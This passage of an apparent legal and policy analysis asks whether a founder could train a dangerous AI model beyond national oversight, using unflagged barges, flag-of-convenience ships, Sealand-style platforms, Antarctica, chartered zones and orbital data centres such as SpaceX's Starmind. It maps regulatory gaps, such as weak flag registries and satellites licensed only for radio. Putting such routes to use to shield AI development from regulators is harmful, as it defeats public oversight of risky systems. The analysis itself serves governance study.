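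Article 87 gives states the freedom to construct artificial islands on the high seas, but they must have due regard for the interests of other states. Under Article 89, no state can validly claim sovereignty over any part of the high seas, and under Article 60 an artificial island has no territorial sea of its own. Del Complex, which announced the sovereign AI barges in 2023, also relied on the Montevideo Convention of 1933, which requires a state to have a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. McDonough Monroy accepts that general international law, not the law of the sea, determines whether a new state exists. He finds that states have been overwhelmingly reluctant to recognise platforms like these.

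It is less clear who governs a floating platform that has neither an engine nor a flag. McDonough Monroy infers from two articles on pollution from seabed work that the platform falls under the jurisdiction of the state that sets it up. Those articles only weakly support a rule about computing, and he acknowledges that the convention does not provide for an artificial island that no state controls. Laws based on nationality partly fill this gap. American criminal law, for example, applies to certain serious offences by or against Americans in places outside any nation's jurisdiction, but training an AI model is not one of those offences.

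The law on ships is clearer. Article 91 lets each state set conditions for registering ships, but requires a "genuine link" between the state and the ship. Article 92 gives the state that registered a ship, called the flag state, exclusive jurisdiction over it on the high seas, with a few exceptions. Article 94 requires the flag state to exercise that jurisdiction effectively, which includes keeping a register, having qualified surveyors inspect its ships, and ensuring that crews are competent and follow international safety rules. The flag state could also regulate what the computers on board do, but the convention does not require it to.

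Other states can rarely intervene at sea. Under Article 110 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, unless another treaty permits it, a warship may board a foreign merchant ship only if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that the ship is engaged in piracy, slave trading or unauthorised broadcasting, has no nationality, or really has the same nationality as the warship. Suspicion of dangerous AI development is not a ground for boarding. When a warship does have grounds, an officer checks the ship's documents first and may search further only if suspicion remains. If the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it, the ship is entitled to compensation.

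If the founder's ship flies no flag, any state's warship may board it. A ship that uses two flags for convenience risks the same treatment. Lawyers disagree about what a state may do after boarding. McDonough Monroy thinks every state may enforce its laws on the ship, and American courts have taken a similar view in drug cases since the 1980s. But the convention mentions only boarding and examination, and some lawyers argue that a state needs a further link to the ship, such as a crew member's nationality, before it may seize it or prosecute anyone. The nationalities of the founder's fifty staff would give several states that link.

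In practice, stateless ships sometimes face few consequences. Estonia detained the oil tanker Kiwala in April 2025 because it had no valid flag, and French forces boarded the same ship, by then called Boracay, that September. Both countries eventually let it sail on, although French prosecutors charged the captain.

The home states of the founder and the staff can make rules that apply to them on any kind of vessel or platform. The table shows what the law of the sea adds.

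| What the founder uses | Whose rules govern it | Who may board it |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed platform in an economic zone or on a continental shelf | The coastal state's | The coastal state |
| A registered ship on the high seas | The flag state's | The flag state; other states with its consent or on Article 110 grounds |
| An unflagged barge on the high seas | Those of its owner's and staff's home states, and possibly any state's | Any state's warship |

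### Flags of convenience

A registered ship is the founder's best option at sea, provided that the flag state does not interfere. Many owners register ships in countries with which they have little connection, a practice known as using a flag of convenience. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands together register more than two-fifths of the world's merchant shipping by tonnage. They earn registration fees, and an owner who dislikes one registry's rules can move to another, so a registry that asked difficult questions would lose business.

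The safeguards against this are weak. In a 1999 case about the tanker Saiga, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that the genuine-link requirement exists to make flag states carry out their duties, and does not let other states challenge a ship's registration. A 1986 treaty that would have defined the link more strictly never came into force. Under Article 94, a state with clear grounds to think a ship is not under proper control may report this to the flag state, which must investigate and then act "if appropriate". Article 92 forbids a ship to change flags during a voyage unless there is a real change of registry, so an owner can still switch from an inconvenient flag state to another.

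The founder could therefore register a computing ship in a country with no AI law, sail it to the high seas, and object if a foreign navy tried to board it. All of this would be lawful under the rules that govern ships, and it is the closest the founder could come to a legal escape at sea. American law would still apply to the founder and the Delaware company, but American officers would need the flag state's permission, or one of the Article 110 grounds, to board the ship and enforce it.

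States have responded to lax flag registries by inspecting ships in port. A port is part of a state's territory, so the state's inspectors may board any visiting merchant ship, whatever flag it flies. European maritime authorities have coordinated these inspections since 1982 under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, and other regions have similar arrangements. Inspectors check ships against international conventions on safety, pollution and working conditions. The authorities can detain a ship until its owner corrects serious faults, and can ban ships that repeatedly break the rules from their ports. They also inspect ships more often if other ships under the same flag have a poor record, which gives registries a reason to enforce the rules.

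Port inspection works well for cargo ships because they earn their income by visiting ports. The founder's ship could stay at sea for years while other vessels brought fuel, spare parts and new staff. It would have to come in occasionally, since international rules require two inspections of a cargo ship's hull in any five years, usually in dry dock. But no shipping convention covers the training of AI models, so the inspectors would look for problems such as corroded plates and faulty lifeboats. A port state could pass its own rule requiring computing ships to open their records before they enter. It could also apply the rule to the supply vessels, if it could identify them.

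### Pirate radio

In the 1960s Britain found a way to act against offshore businesses without boarding their ships. The BBC then had a legal monopoly on radio and played much less pop music than listeners wanted. Radio Caroline and other "pirate" stations began broadcasting from ships outside Britain's territorial waters, which extended only three miles. The stations were profitable. *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (Grimmelmann, 2012) cites estimates that one of Radio Caroline's two stations took £15,000 a week in 1965 and that Radio London sold more than £1 million of advertising in 1966.

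Some pirate broadcasters used abandoned wartime forts, a few of which turned out to be too close to land. Roy Bates, a former army major, ran Radio Essex from a fort about a mile and a half offshore until a court found it was inside British waters and fined him £100 in November 1966. To deal with stations farther out, Parliament passed the Marine, &c., Broadcasting (Offences) Act, which took effect on 14 August 1967. The Act made it an offence for British citizens to take part in broadcasts from the high seas, for anyone in Britain to assist them, and for businesses to advertise on them. The government could enforce most of this on land, against people and companies already within its reach.

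The Act drove most of the stations off the air, but Radio Caroline kept broadcasting from ships, with interruptions, for two more decades. Officials knew that the Act would not cover a station that foreigners ran and supplied entirely from abroad. A European treaty was meant to deal with such stations, but countries were slow to ratify it.

Article 109 of the United Nations convention later went further by allowing an offshore broadcaster to be prosecuted by the flag state, the state where the installation is registered, the broadcaster's home state, any state where people can receive the signal, or any state whose authorised radio suffers interference. These states may also arrest the broadcaster and seize the equipment on the high seas. The article covers only radio and television for the general public, so it would not apply to a computing ship that exchanges data with particular customers.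 But it shows that states can agree to make an exception to the flag state's exclusive control when they dislike an offshore activity enough.

Any government could copy the 1967 Act for AI by forbidding its citizens to work on an unlicensed offshore cluster and forbidding anyone in its territory to supply the cluster or buy from it. The ban on buying would hurt the founder less than the advertising ban hurt the pirates, who needed income every month. A founder with several billion dollars could train a model for a long time before selling anything. The ban on supplying would probably matter more, because a 100-megawatt cluster needs far more equipment and maintenance than a radio transmitter.

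### Sealand and HavenCo

Bates had already found another fort, an anti-aircraft platform called Roughs Tower seven miles from the coast, and he moved there at the end of 1966. His side fought Radio Caroline's crew for it, throwing petrol bombs, and he had sole possession by the autumn of 1967. British officials offered him £5,000 to leave, but he demanded £90,000. On 2 September 1967 he declared the platform the independent Principality of Sealand, with himself as prince.

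The following May, Bates's son Michael fired a pistol across the bow of a ship working on a nearby buoy. Prosecutors charged father and son with firearms offences, but in October 1968 the court held that Parliament had never extended the relevant criminal jurisdiction to the platform. Bates treated this as support for his claim to independence, but the judgment was about how far British law extended at the time, and Parliament could have extended it further.

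The government considered doing so. Its lawyers drafted a bill, and the Ministry of Defence planned to land troops by helicopter or bring a frigate alongside. But officials meeting in November 1968 concluded that Bates was "doing no actual harm, so far as was known", and that nothing justified force or special legislation. Grimmelmann notes that the ministry was still planning to reoccupy the platform in 1983. In 1987 Britain extended its territorial sea to 12 nautical miles, an area that includes the platform. So Sealand has survived because British governments did not think it worth removing. They might have decided differently about a platform used to train a dangerous AI model.

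Sealand's supporters also argue that other governments have recognised it in practice, by stamping its passports and by sending a diplomat when it held a German hostage in 1978. *Sealand and HavenCo Part IV* calls this "gotcha" recognition, because those governments generally say they did not intend to recognise Sealand.

In 2000 a group of American entrepreneurs tried to turn the platform into a refuge for data. Their company, HavenCo, would host sites that were illegal elsewhere, such as online casinos, and store company records where no court could demand them. It would not allow spam, hacking or child pornography. The founders told reporters about machine rooms filled with nitrogen and guards with heavy machine guns, and forecast that revenue could reach $65 million by the end of the third year.

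Little of this happened. The machine rooms never contained nitrogen or many servers. HavenCo had about ten customers, most of them gambling sites. The company that provided its cable connection to England went bankrupt in the dot-com crash, and HavenCo switched to a satellite link that carried 128 kilobits a second, about as much as a good home connection at the time. Attacks that flooded its network sometimes took it offline for days.

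HavenCo also fell out with the Bates family. Its business plan had listed a breach of contract by the family as the only risk from Sealand, and had called it unlikely. In 2002 the family rejected a plan to stream films from the platform, fearing that the United States would press Britain to act against Sealand. That November, Sealand agreed to take over HavenCo and restructure its debts. Ryan Lackey, a co-founder of HavenCo, says the family broke the agreement within days, shut him out and kept his equipment, so that HavenCo was "effectively nationalized". Michael Bates disputes this and says he too put a great deal into the company for almost no return. HavenCo's website went offline in 2008.

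The legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu attribute HavenCo's failure to governments' power over banks and other intermediaries. Grimmelmann thinks this is right but incomplete. In his view, HavenCo failed because too little law protected it. The company helped its customers avoid national laws, but it relied on international law to protect Sealand from other countries and on Sealand's law to protect the company from the Bates family. Sealand had no independent institutions that could make the family keep its promises, and HavenCo had rejected the authority of any outside court that might have done so.

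Grimmelmann also argues that Sealand lacked customers because a company that kept its email there was still subject to the courts wherever it did business. A judge could order the company to produce the email, and could jail executives who refused. The company could avoid this only by leaving those places entirely, and most companies want to do business there.

The founder of an AI project needs customers less than HavenCo did, because the model itself may be valuable. But a founder who relied on a host like Sealand would run a greater risk of losing everything. The Bates family took over some servers and a few gambling accounts, whereas a host that took over the founder's cluster would gain up to $5 billion of chips and perhaps the model weights.

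### Platforms that governments removed

Other governments were less patient than Britain. In 1968 the Italian engineer Giorgio Rosa declared independence on Rose Island, a platform he had built in the Adriatic just outside Italian territorial waters. Italian police occupied it within two months. The navy blew it up early in 1969, and a storm destroyed what was left.

In January 1972 a group backed by Michael Oliver, a property developer from Nevada, declared the Republic of Minerva on two arguably unclaimed reefs in the South Pacific, where they had piled up sand to make dry land. The project led Tonga to claim the reefs that June and send an expedition to take possession. Neighbouring states supported Tonga's claim in September.

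The most recent attempt was in early 2019, when Chad Elwartowski, an American, and his Thai partner, Supranee Thepdet, moved into a floating cabin just beyond Thailand's territorial sea. The cabin was well inside Thailand's exclusive economic zone, where Article 60 applies, though Elwartowski maintained that it was in international waters. In April the Thai authorities accused the couple of threatening the country's sovereignty, an offence that can carry the death penalty. The couple went into hiding, and the navy towed the cabin away.

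In 2020 Elwartowski and his associates bought a cruise ship, renamed it the Satoshi and planned to moor it off Panama as a floating community. This time the host government cooperated, but the group could not get insurance and sold the ship without opening it to residents.

These projects were small and unarmed, so their removal is weak evidence of how a state would fare against a strong opponent. But it shows that a government may act within months even when a project does no obvious harm. All three platforms were close enough to a state for it to see a threat to its authority and send a few boats. A ship in the middle of the South Pacific would be much less likely to provoke a state.

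### Private islands, Antarctica and chartered zones

A person who buys an island is still subject to the law of the state it belongs to. Before going to Sealand, HavenCo co-founder Sean Hastings started a data business on Anguilla, a British overseas territory in the Caribbean. He found that gambling and pornography were illegal there and that a court order could close a company. Grimmelmann reports that Hastings's associate Vince Cate bought Mozambican citizenship for about $5,000 and then renounced his American citizenship. But a business on Anguilla is subject to Anguillan law, whatever its owner's nationality.

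The largest area of land that no state claims is Marie Byrd Land in western Antarctica, which covers about 1.6 million square kilometres. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 suspends the claims that seven states have made elsewhere on the continent and bars new ones. It binds its member states, which apply its rules to their own people. Britain, for example, requires British expeditions to have a permit. A 1991 protocol to the treaty also requires an environmental assessment before most activities.

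A founder might avoid these rules if their citizenship, company and port of departure were all in countries outside the treaty. But the treaty also lets its leading members send observers to inspect any station, installation or equipment in Antarctica at any time. Flag states have not agreed to general inspections like these on the high seas, so the founder would be more open to inspection in Marie Byrd Land than on a ship.

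The founder of a special economic zone instead accepts a state's sovereignty in return for a promise of lighter rules. Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán, is among the most ambitious examples. An American company developed it under a 2013 law that allowed private zones to have their own taxes, commercial rules and dispute resolution, while the Honduran constitution and criminal law still applied. Businesses in regulated industries there can choose another country's rules from an approved list or propose their own. A developer could try to negotiate rules for AI in the same way.

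The Honduran Congress repealed Próspera's founding law in 2022, and in September 2024 the Supreme Court declared the zones unconstitutional. The company says Honduras had guaranteed its legal position for fifty years, and has brought an international arbitration claim for about $10.8 billion. At the start of 2026, the claim was unresolved and Próspera's businesses were still operating. Nasry Asfura, whose party created the zones, became president that January. He may leave Próspera alone, but that would not restore its legal basis.

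Próspera's experience is partly encouraging for the founder. The zone was still operating more than three years after Congress repealed the law that authorized it, so a host's promise might last long enough for a founder who needed a few months to finish training a model. But even if the company wins, the tribunal can award money but cannot keep the Honduran police out of the zone.

### Data centres at sea in 2026

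Companies have put data centres in the sea, but mainly to cool and power them. Chin and colleagues describe Microsoft's Project Natick, a sealed capsule with 864 servers that spent just over two years on the seabed off Orkney, Scotland. The servers failed at one-eighth the rate of comparable ones on land. Microsoft has since ended the project. In China, a company called Highlander opened a site off Hainan in 2023, and more are planned near Shanghai and Guangdong. Chin and colleagues describe the Hainan site once as a submerged module and once as a floating platform with about 400 server racks, so its exact form is unclear. The American company Subsea Cloud aimed to install its first commercial capsules in Puget Sound and the North Sea in 2025 or 2026. Samsung and OpenAI announced in October 2025 that they would explore floating data centres.

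Chin and colleagues attribute the move offshore to cheap cooling, nearby wind and tidal power, and shortages of land and fresh water. The regulations they mention are mostly planning rules. Singapore paused approvals for new data centres on land from 2019 to 2022, and a modular platform can be ready in 6 to 12 months, against 18 to 36 for a large site on land. They suggest that operators use offshore sites for work such as AI training, which data-residency laws are less likely to restrict, and send regulated data to countries where they can comply with the rules. This falls well short of a plan to escape oversight. The Chinese projects have official backing, since the government has made offshore data infrastructure a strategic priority.

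Cost alone would not keep the founder from building at sea. Chin and colleagues estimate that an offshore platform costs $15 million to $25 million per 10 megawatts, or $150 million to $250 million for 100 megawatts, which is a small addition to $3 billion or more of chips. Distance is a bigger obstacle. They expect offshore sites to be 50 to 200 kilometres from land, with cables to the shore for power and data, but the high seas generally begin at about 370 kilometres. A data centre built on this model would therefore be in some state's economic zone and subject to Article 60. Based on Chin and colleagues' figures for average output, running the cluster on wind power beyond the zone would take 12 to 17 of today's largest turbines, as well as batteries for calm weather.

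The exception is Del Complex, an art project that Sterling Crispin presents as a corporation. Its announcement gave escaping AI regulation as a purpose.

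## Does computing in space escape the law?

The founder could also put the cluster in orbit. The law ties a satellite to a government more tightly than it ties a ship, even though orbit has no coastal states or ports.

The main law is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 (United Nations, 2002), which more than 110 states have joined, including the United States, Russia and China. During the negotiations, the Soviet Union wanted to reserve space for governments, while the United States wanted to allow companies too. They agreed that companies could operate in space if a state takes responsibility for them.

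### What the Outer Space Treaty requires

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty bars states from appropriating outer space, the Moon or any other celestial body, whether by claiming sovereignty, by occupation or "by any other means". State law can still apply in a place that no state can own, as it does on the high seas. Article II also makes it harder to found a new state in orbit, since a state needs territory.

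Because the article mentions only "national" appropriation, a few people have argued that individuals may claim land in space. The American Gregory Nemitz claimed the asteroid Eros and sent NASA a $20 parking bill after one of its spacecraft landed there in 2001. American courts dismissed his lawsuit. In 2016 the Russian businessman Igor Ashurbeyli proclaimed a "space nation" called Asgardia, and a year later it had a small satellite in orbit holding about half a terabyte of members' files. No state has recognised Asgardia. The satellite went up on an American rocket from Virginia, so under the treaty the United States was liable for any damage the satellite did.

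Article VI matters most to a private operator. It makes states internationally responsible for "national activities" in space, including those of companies, which need "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". The state must answer to the treaty's other members if the company breaks the rules, whereas on land it would normally answer to other states only if it had directed the company or carelessly failed to prevent the harm. A government that ignored the founder's satellites would therefore breach its own obligations.

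The treaty does not define the "appropriate" state. It could be the state where the company is incorporated, the state whose citizens control it, the state it launches from or the state that registers the satellite. For an American founder with a Delaware company, the United States qualifies on at least the first two readings.

Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty makes a state liable for damage that a space object does to another member state or its people. Liability falls on the state that launches the object, the state that procures the launch, and the state whose territory or facility is used for it. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, these launching states must pay for damage on the ground or to aircraft even if they were not at fault. They must pay for damage in space only if they were at fault. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered debris over northern Canada.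 Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union eventually paid 3 million. A launching state remains liable even if the satellite's owner later sells it to a foreign buyer, which gives governments a financial reason to check what they let companies launch.

Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the state that registers a space object keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it and anyone aboard. The state of registry resembles a ship's flag state, but an owner cannot change it as easily. The Registration Convention, which took effect in 1976, lets only a launching state register an object, and if there are several, they must agree on which of them will do so. In 1998 the satellite organisation Intelsat transferred several satellites to a Dutch company, New Skies. The Netherlands accepted responsibility for how the company ran them, but maintained that it was not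 a launching state and so could not register them as one.

Article VIII gives a state authority, but its legislature must still pass laws to exercise it. Congress has done so for patents, treating an invention made aboard an American space object as made in the United States. It has also extended federal law on serious crimes to spacecraft on the American register. Congress, or an agency it has empowered, would likewise have to write any rule on AI aboard satellites.

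These articles make it very hard for a space operator to belong to no state. At sea, the founder could have an unflagged barge towed out of port, but a rocket has to launch from somewhere, and the state it launches from becomes liable for the satellite on board even if nobody registers it. US law requires American citizens and companies to have a licence wherever in the world they launch, including from the ocean. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration licensed the launches that a company called Sea Launch made from a converted oil platform in the Pacific between 1999 and 2014.

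### Starmind

Starmind, SpaceX's plan for computing satellites, is the largest test so far of how a government applies these duties to AI. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which merged with his AI company xAI in February 2026. SpaceX now develops AI models, builds satellites and owns the rockets that launch them.

On 30 January 2026, SpaceX applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio transmitters in the United States, for permission to operate data centres in orbit. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) describes a system of up to one million satellites at altitudes between 500 and 2,000 kilometres. Lasers would connect the satellites to one another and to Starlink, SpaceX's existing internet network, which would pass the traffic to the ground. SpaceX also asked the FCC to waive the deadlines for deploying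 the satellites and the bond that operators forfeit if they miss those deadlines.

Amazon Leo (2026), Amazon's satellite broadband business, petitioned the FCC to reject SpaceX's application as incomplete. It called the filing a "publicity and narrative-shaping exercise" and warned that other operators would have to plan around a constellation that "may never exist". SpaceX answered in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) that demand for AI computing is surging and that orbit offers abundant sunlight and a way to radiate heat. The satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society also objected, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026).

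The FCC approved the plan on 25 November 2026 in order DA 26-1273. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026) reports that SpaceX will lose the authorisation if it misses the order's deadlines. The table gives the deadlines and, for scale, the power the satellites could generate at 250 kilowatts each, the peak figure in New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*.

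| Deadline | Satellites operating | Combined peak power | Satellites added per day since the previous deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2033 | 1 | 0.25 megawatts | – |
| 25 November 2035 | 100,000 | 25 gigawatts | 137 |
| 25 November 2038 | 500,000 | 125 gigawatts | 365 |
| 25 November 2040 | 1,000,000 | 250 gigawatts | 684 |

The last column assumes that SpaceX only just meets each deadline. An earlier start would spread the launches out, but even reaching 100,000 satellites by late 2035 would require launching an average of about 30 a day from now on. Starlink had just over 11,000 satellites in space when the FCC issued the order, more than seven years after its first large launch.

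The order also limits where SpaceX may put the satellites. GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026) describes six altitude bands. The FCC accepted SpaceX's debris plan for the two below 600 kilometres. The other four start at 686 kilometres or higher, and SpaceX must apply to modify its licence and submit a final debris plan before using them. Height matters because thin air slows satellites in low orbits until they burn up, while a dead satellite several hundred kilometres higher can stay up for decades or centuries. The FCC normally requires operators to bring satellites down within five years of the end of their mission. SpaceX wanted permission to move some of the higher ones into other orbits around the Earth or into orbit around the sun, and the FCC put off that decision.

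This condition may affect nearly the whole project. *Орбита не резиновая* (2026), a report published by the Russian technology site iXBT, puts all 998,240 satellites between 686 and 1,002 kilometres. That conflicts with GeekRadar's account of two lower bands, though both could be roughly right if the lower bands hold few satellites. In that case, SpaceX has permission in principle for a million satellites but can so far deploy only a small fraction of them.

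The remaining conditions concern radio use and reporting. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* reports that SpaceX may use its assigned radio frequencies only for backup and emergency control, and must stop transmitting at once if it causes documented harmful interference. According to GeekRadar, SpaceX must also report twice a year on how many satellites are in orbit, how many have re-entered and how often operators had to act to avoid a close approach.

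GeekRadar, CircleID and IBTimes UK mention no conditions on the AI that will run on board. By their accounts, SpaceX must tell the government where each satellite is and how the company will dispose of it, but not which models it runs, who uses them or whether anyone has tested them for dangerous abilities. SpaceX may have to answer such questions under other laws, as it would for a data centre in Texas, but the space licence seems to add no further checks on the AI.

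Starmind does escape some local law. New Atlas points out that a data centre on the ground needs land-use permits and environmental studies, and that local opposition can stop it. Local governments have no authority over orbit. National oversight remains, but for now the FCC is enthusiastic. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, said SpaceX and its competitors were "meeting the moment", and Musk replied that the project would be a great asset to America. The treaty requires a state to supervise but does not say how strictly, and a government that sees a constellation as a national advantage may not look hard for faults.

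### Whether orbital data centres will work

Computing in orbit already works on a tiny scale. In late 2025 the American company Starcloud launched a satellite with a single Nvidia H100 chip and used it to train a very small language model. Reaching the founder's 100 megawatts would take 400 satellites of 250 kilowatts each, and one gigawatt would take 4,000.

Those numbers may be too low because a satellite can only get rid of heat by radiating it, whereas a data centre on the ground can use air or water. A surface radiates P = εσAT⁴ watts, where ε measures how well it radiates compared with a perfect surface, σ is a physical constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸), A is the area in square metres and T is the temperature in kelvin. New Atlas lists a two-sided radiator of 110 square metres for each satellite, so A is 220. With ε at 0.9 and a temperature of 60°C, the radiator would shed about 138 kilowatts,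 a little over half the peak supply. To shed all 250 kilowatts, it would have to run at about 113°C, which is hotter than most AI chips can safely get. This rough calculation leaves out heat arriving from the Earth and the sun, which would make the problem worse.

SpaceX could use chips that tolerate more heat, fit a larger radiator or run below the peak most of the time. At 138 kilowatts per satellite, one gigawatt would take about 7,200 satellites, and the founder would need about 725. An April 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, named heat and collisions as significant challenges for orbital data centres, according to IBTimes UK.

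The cost depends mostly on launch prices and satellite weight. When SpaceX and xAI merged, Musk wrote of satellites that would provide 100 kilowatts of computing per tonne. At that optimistic figure, the founder's cluster would weigh 1,000 tonnes. Launching it at the list price of SpaceX's Falcon Heavy, about $1,500 a kilogram, would cost $1.5 billion, on top of $3 billion to $5 billion for chips and the price of the satellites themselves. If the satellites were four times heavier, launching them would cost $6 billion. Google researchers estimated in 2025 that launch prices would have to fall to around $200 a kilogram, which might happen by the mid-2030s, before data centers in orbit could compete with those on the ground on energy costs.

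SpaceX is relying on its new rocket, Starship, to bring the price down. It has made progress by catching a returning Starship at its Texas launch pad, the Los Angeles Times reports, but the rocket's booster had exploded the day before.

Slow links between satellites would especially hamper training, because a large training run needs tens of thousands of H100-class chips and each satellite would hold only about 170 to 250. The satellites would have to fly very close together or use far faster links than today's. Technicians also cannot replace failed chips in orbit. For the next several years, the founder would do better to train the model on the ground, where states can find the building, and send only the finished weights into orbit.

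### Rules for the hardware but not for the model

Space regulators wrote their rules when a satellite did one job for its whole life. The Registration Convention requires a state to report a space object's orbit and "general function" to the United Nations. A few words such as "data processing" would probably be enough to describe a computing satellite's function, whether it forecast the weather or searched for flaws in a power grid's software.

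The Federal Aviation Administration reviews the cargo on rockets it licenses more closely before launch. It can refuse anything that would endanger public safety, national security or US treaty obligations, but leaves matters under the FCC's authority to the FCC. In principle, the government could use this review to block satellites intended for a dangerous AI system. But the operator can upload new weights after launch, so inspecting the hardware beforehand would not show which model the satellite will later run.

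The FCC supervises satellites throughout their lives. In 2023 it fined the television company Dish $150,000 for failing to move an old satellite far enough out of the way. But its authority comes from a 1934 law on communications, and even its power over debris rests on a broad reading of that law. American courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of their own powers in 2024, so an FCC condition on AI models would probably lead to a lawsuit.

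The FCC has also moved towards lighter licensing, replacing its satellite rules in July 2026 with a new set called Part 100. Mondaq's *FCC Adopts Landscape-Shifting Space Licensing Overhaul* describes a "licensing assembly line" in which many applicants certify that they meet fixed standards instead of submitting detailed evidence. Those standards are mainly meant to prevent radio interference and reduce the risk from debris. The agency also dropped surety bonds for most licences and extended the usual licence to 20 years. Mondaq's *Ground Control To Major Reform* (2026) predicts that straightforward applications will become much easier to process and some will no longer be needed.

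Laser links could leave the FCC even less to supervise. Starmind needs an FCC licence because its satellites carry backup radios. A satellite that communicated only by laser would transmit nothing on the frequencies that the FCC controls, but its operator could not recover it if the laser failed. The FCC has asked for comments on links between satellites, and the Office of Space Commerce, part of the US Commerce Department, has invited companies to express interest in certification for "novel" space activities. Whichever agency takes on the task, the United States still has a duty to the treaty's other members to supervise such a satellite.

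Governments can supervise what a satellite does, as the United States already does with cameras. A private American operator needs a separate licence to photograph the Earth from orbit, and the government can restrict which pictures the operator takes or sells to protect national security. In 2018 SpaceX cut off the live video from one of its rockets because it lacked a licence for the camera. Congress could create a similar licence for AI in orbit. The licence would need to cover each model the operator uploaded, and officials would need a way to check what the operator told them about those models.

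Liability rules also fit hardware better than software. The Liability Convention defines damage as death, injury, harm to health, or loss of or damage to property. If one of the founder's satellites fell on a house, the launching states would have to pay. If a model on the satellite broke into a bank's computers, lawyers would have to argue over whether the space object had caused the loss. The founder could still face prosecution under the bank's national law, but the launching states might owe nothing, which gives them less financial reason to supervise the model.

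### Launching through a permissive state

The founder could also choose a lenient state rather than try to escape them all, much as shipowners use flags of convenience. The founder would set up a company in a country with few space rules, and the company would buy a launch. The country would then register the satellites, claiming that it had procured the launch through the company. States disagree about whether a private purchase makes the company's home country a launching state, so a willing government has some room to make this claim.

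Small states have sold access to space before. In the late 1980s Tonga applied to the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency that coordinates radio frequencies, for 16 positions above the equator where a satellite stays over the same spot on Earth. It obtained several and rented them to foreign companies. In 2021 Rwanda filed plans with the same agency for about 327,000 satellites on behalf of E-Space, a company founded by the American entrepreneur Greg Wyler. A poor country with no rockets can therefore file plans for a company's constellation, though it may lack the engineers to supervise the project and have little interest in doing so.

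The case of Swarm Technologies suggests that an American company could not escape US law by launching its satellites from another country. In December 2017 the FCC refused the Californian company permission for four satellites because they were so small that other operators might be unable to track them. Swarm launched them anyway the following month, on an Indian rocket. The FCC found out, and Swarm agreed to pay $900,000, though the satellites stayed in orbit. The United States had failed to prevent the launch but could still punish the company. A foreign company with no American offices, staff or ground stations would have had less to fear from the FCC.

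Launching from a state outside the treaty is a poor option. Of the countries that have put a satellite into orbit on their own rockets, only Iran has not ratified the treaty. An American who bought an Iranian launch would break US sanctions and probably commit a crime. A member state could also withdraw from the treaty, but withdrawal takes effect only after a year.

The treaty has no equivalent of the warship's right to board a stateless vessel. If the state of registry neglected its duties, other states could complain, demand compensation for damage, or ask for consultations under Article IX if they expected harmful interference with their own activities in space. None of these steps would let them switch off a satellite, so they would have to act on the ground against the company, its customers and the people who send the satellite commands. The founder's fifty staff would be on Earth,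 in some state's territory or aboard some state's ship.

### Which state's data law applies

A computing satellite passes over many countries in a single orbit, but this gives them no authority over it, because national airspace does not extend into orbit. Legal conflicts arise instead from where the operator and users are based. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, lets US authorities demand data that an American provider controls, wherever it is stored. The European Union's data protection law covers companies anywhere that offer services to people in Europe, and restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the union. The law does not specify whether sending data to a satellite counts as such a transfer. India requires payment companies to store their data only in India, which rules out storing it on an orbiting server. An American operator with European and Indian customers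 might have to break one of these laws to obey another.

The JURIST essay on a "Jurisdictional Mirage" in orbit calls this situation a legal vacuum. Its strongest evidence is that the space treaties don't address data or AI, and that states with good claims over a server may be unable to inspect or seize it.

The opposing view is that several layers of law apply at once. The Outer Space Treaty makes a state responsible for the operator's activities in space, that state's licence binds the operator, data laws apply based on where users are, and courts can give orders to the company on Earth. The International Space Station has worked this way for decades. Each partner keeps jurisdiction over the modules it registered. Existing law did not settle every problem, so the partners added a separate agreement on who may prosecute an astronaut and whose patent law covers an invention.

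The layered view is right that the legal authority exists. The United States could pass a law covering every model on every American satellite, and Article VIII would support it. Writers who see a vacuum are right that no such rule seems to exist yet, and that a state of registry that does not want one can leave the gap open. The gap gives the founder no lasting protection, because one legislature can close it.

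One proposal to resolve the overlapping claims is a "digital flag state". In its basic form, it would extend the rule for ships to computers in orbit, so that a single state, presumably the state of registry, would govern the satellite and the data and software aboard. Operators would know which law to follow, and people harmed by the system would know which government to complain to. That government could no longer say it had licensed only the radio.

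The proposal would also extend the problem of flags of convenience to satellites. The founder would benefit from this more than SpaceX, which already has American factories, launch pads and government contracts. European governments would also have to give up powers they now hold over anyone who serves people in Europe, and they have shown little sign of wanting to. A stricter version could avoid some of these problems by keeping the users' states involved and denying the status to any state that did not inspect the models on its satellites. States would probably need a new agreement for this, because the present treaties do not require such inspections.

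### The Moon and Mars

A cluster on the Moon would be subject to the same articles and also to Article XII, which does not cover satellites. Article XII opens all stations, installations and equipment on the Moon and other celestial bodies to representatives of other member states, on a reciprocal basis and with reasonable advance notice. The United States could ask to visit a Chinese lunar data centre if it was willing to receive Chinese visitors at its own. An operator in orbit therefore has a stronger legal right to keep inspectors out than one on the Moon. However, Article XII does not mention access to software, and a visitor who saw only the racks of chips would learn little about what they were computing.

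In 2020, readers of Starlink's terms of service noticed a clause in which customers "recognize Mars as a free planet" and agree that no government on Earth has authority or sovereignty over activities there. Settlers would resolve disputes on Mars under principles they established themselves. The same terms placed services on Earth, on the Moon and in orbit around either of them under California law, so even on SpaceX's own wording the Mars clause would not exempt Starmind from state law.

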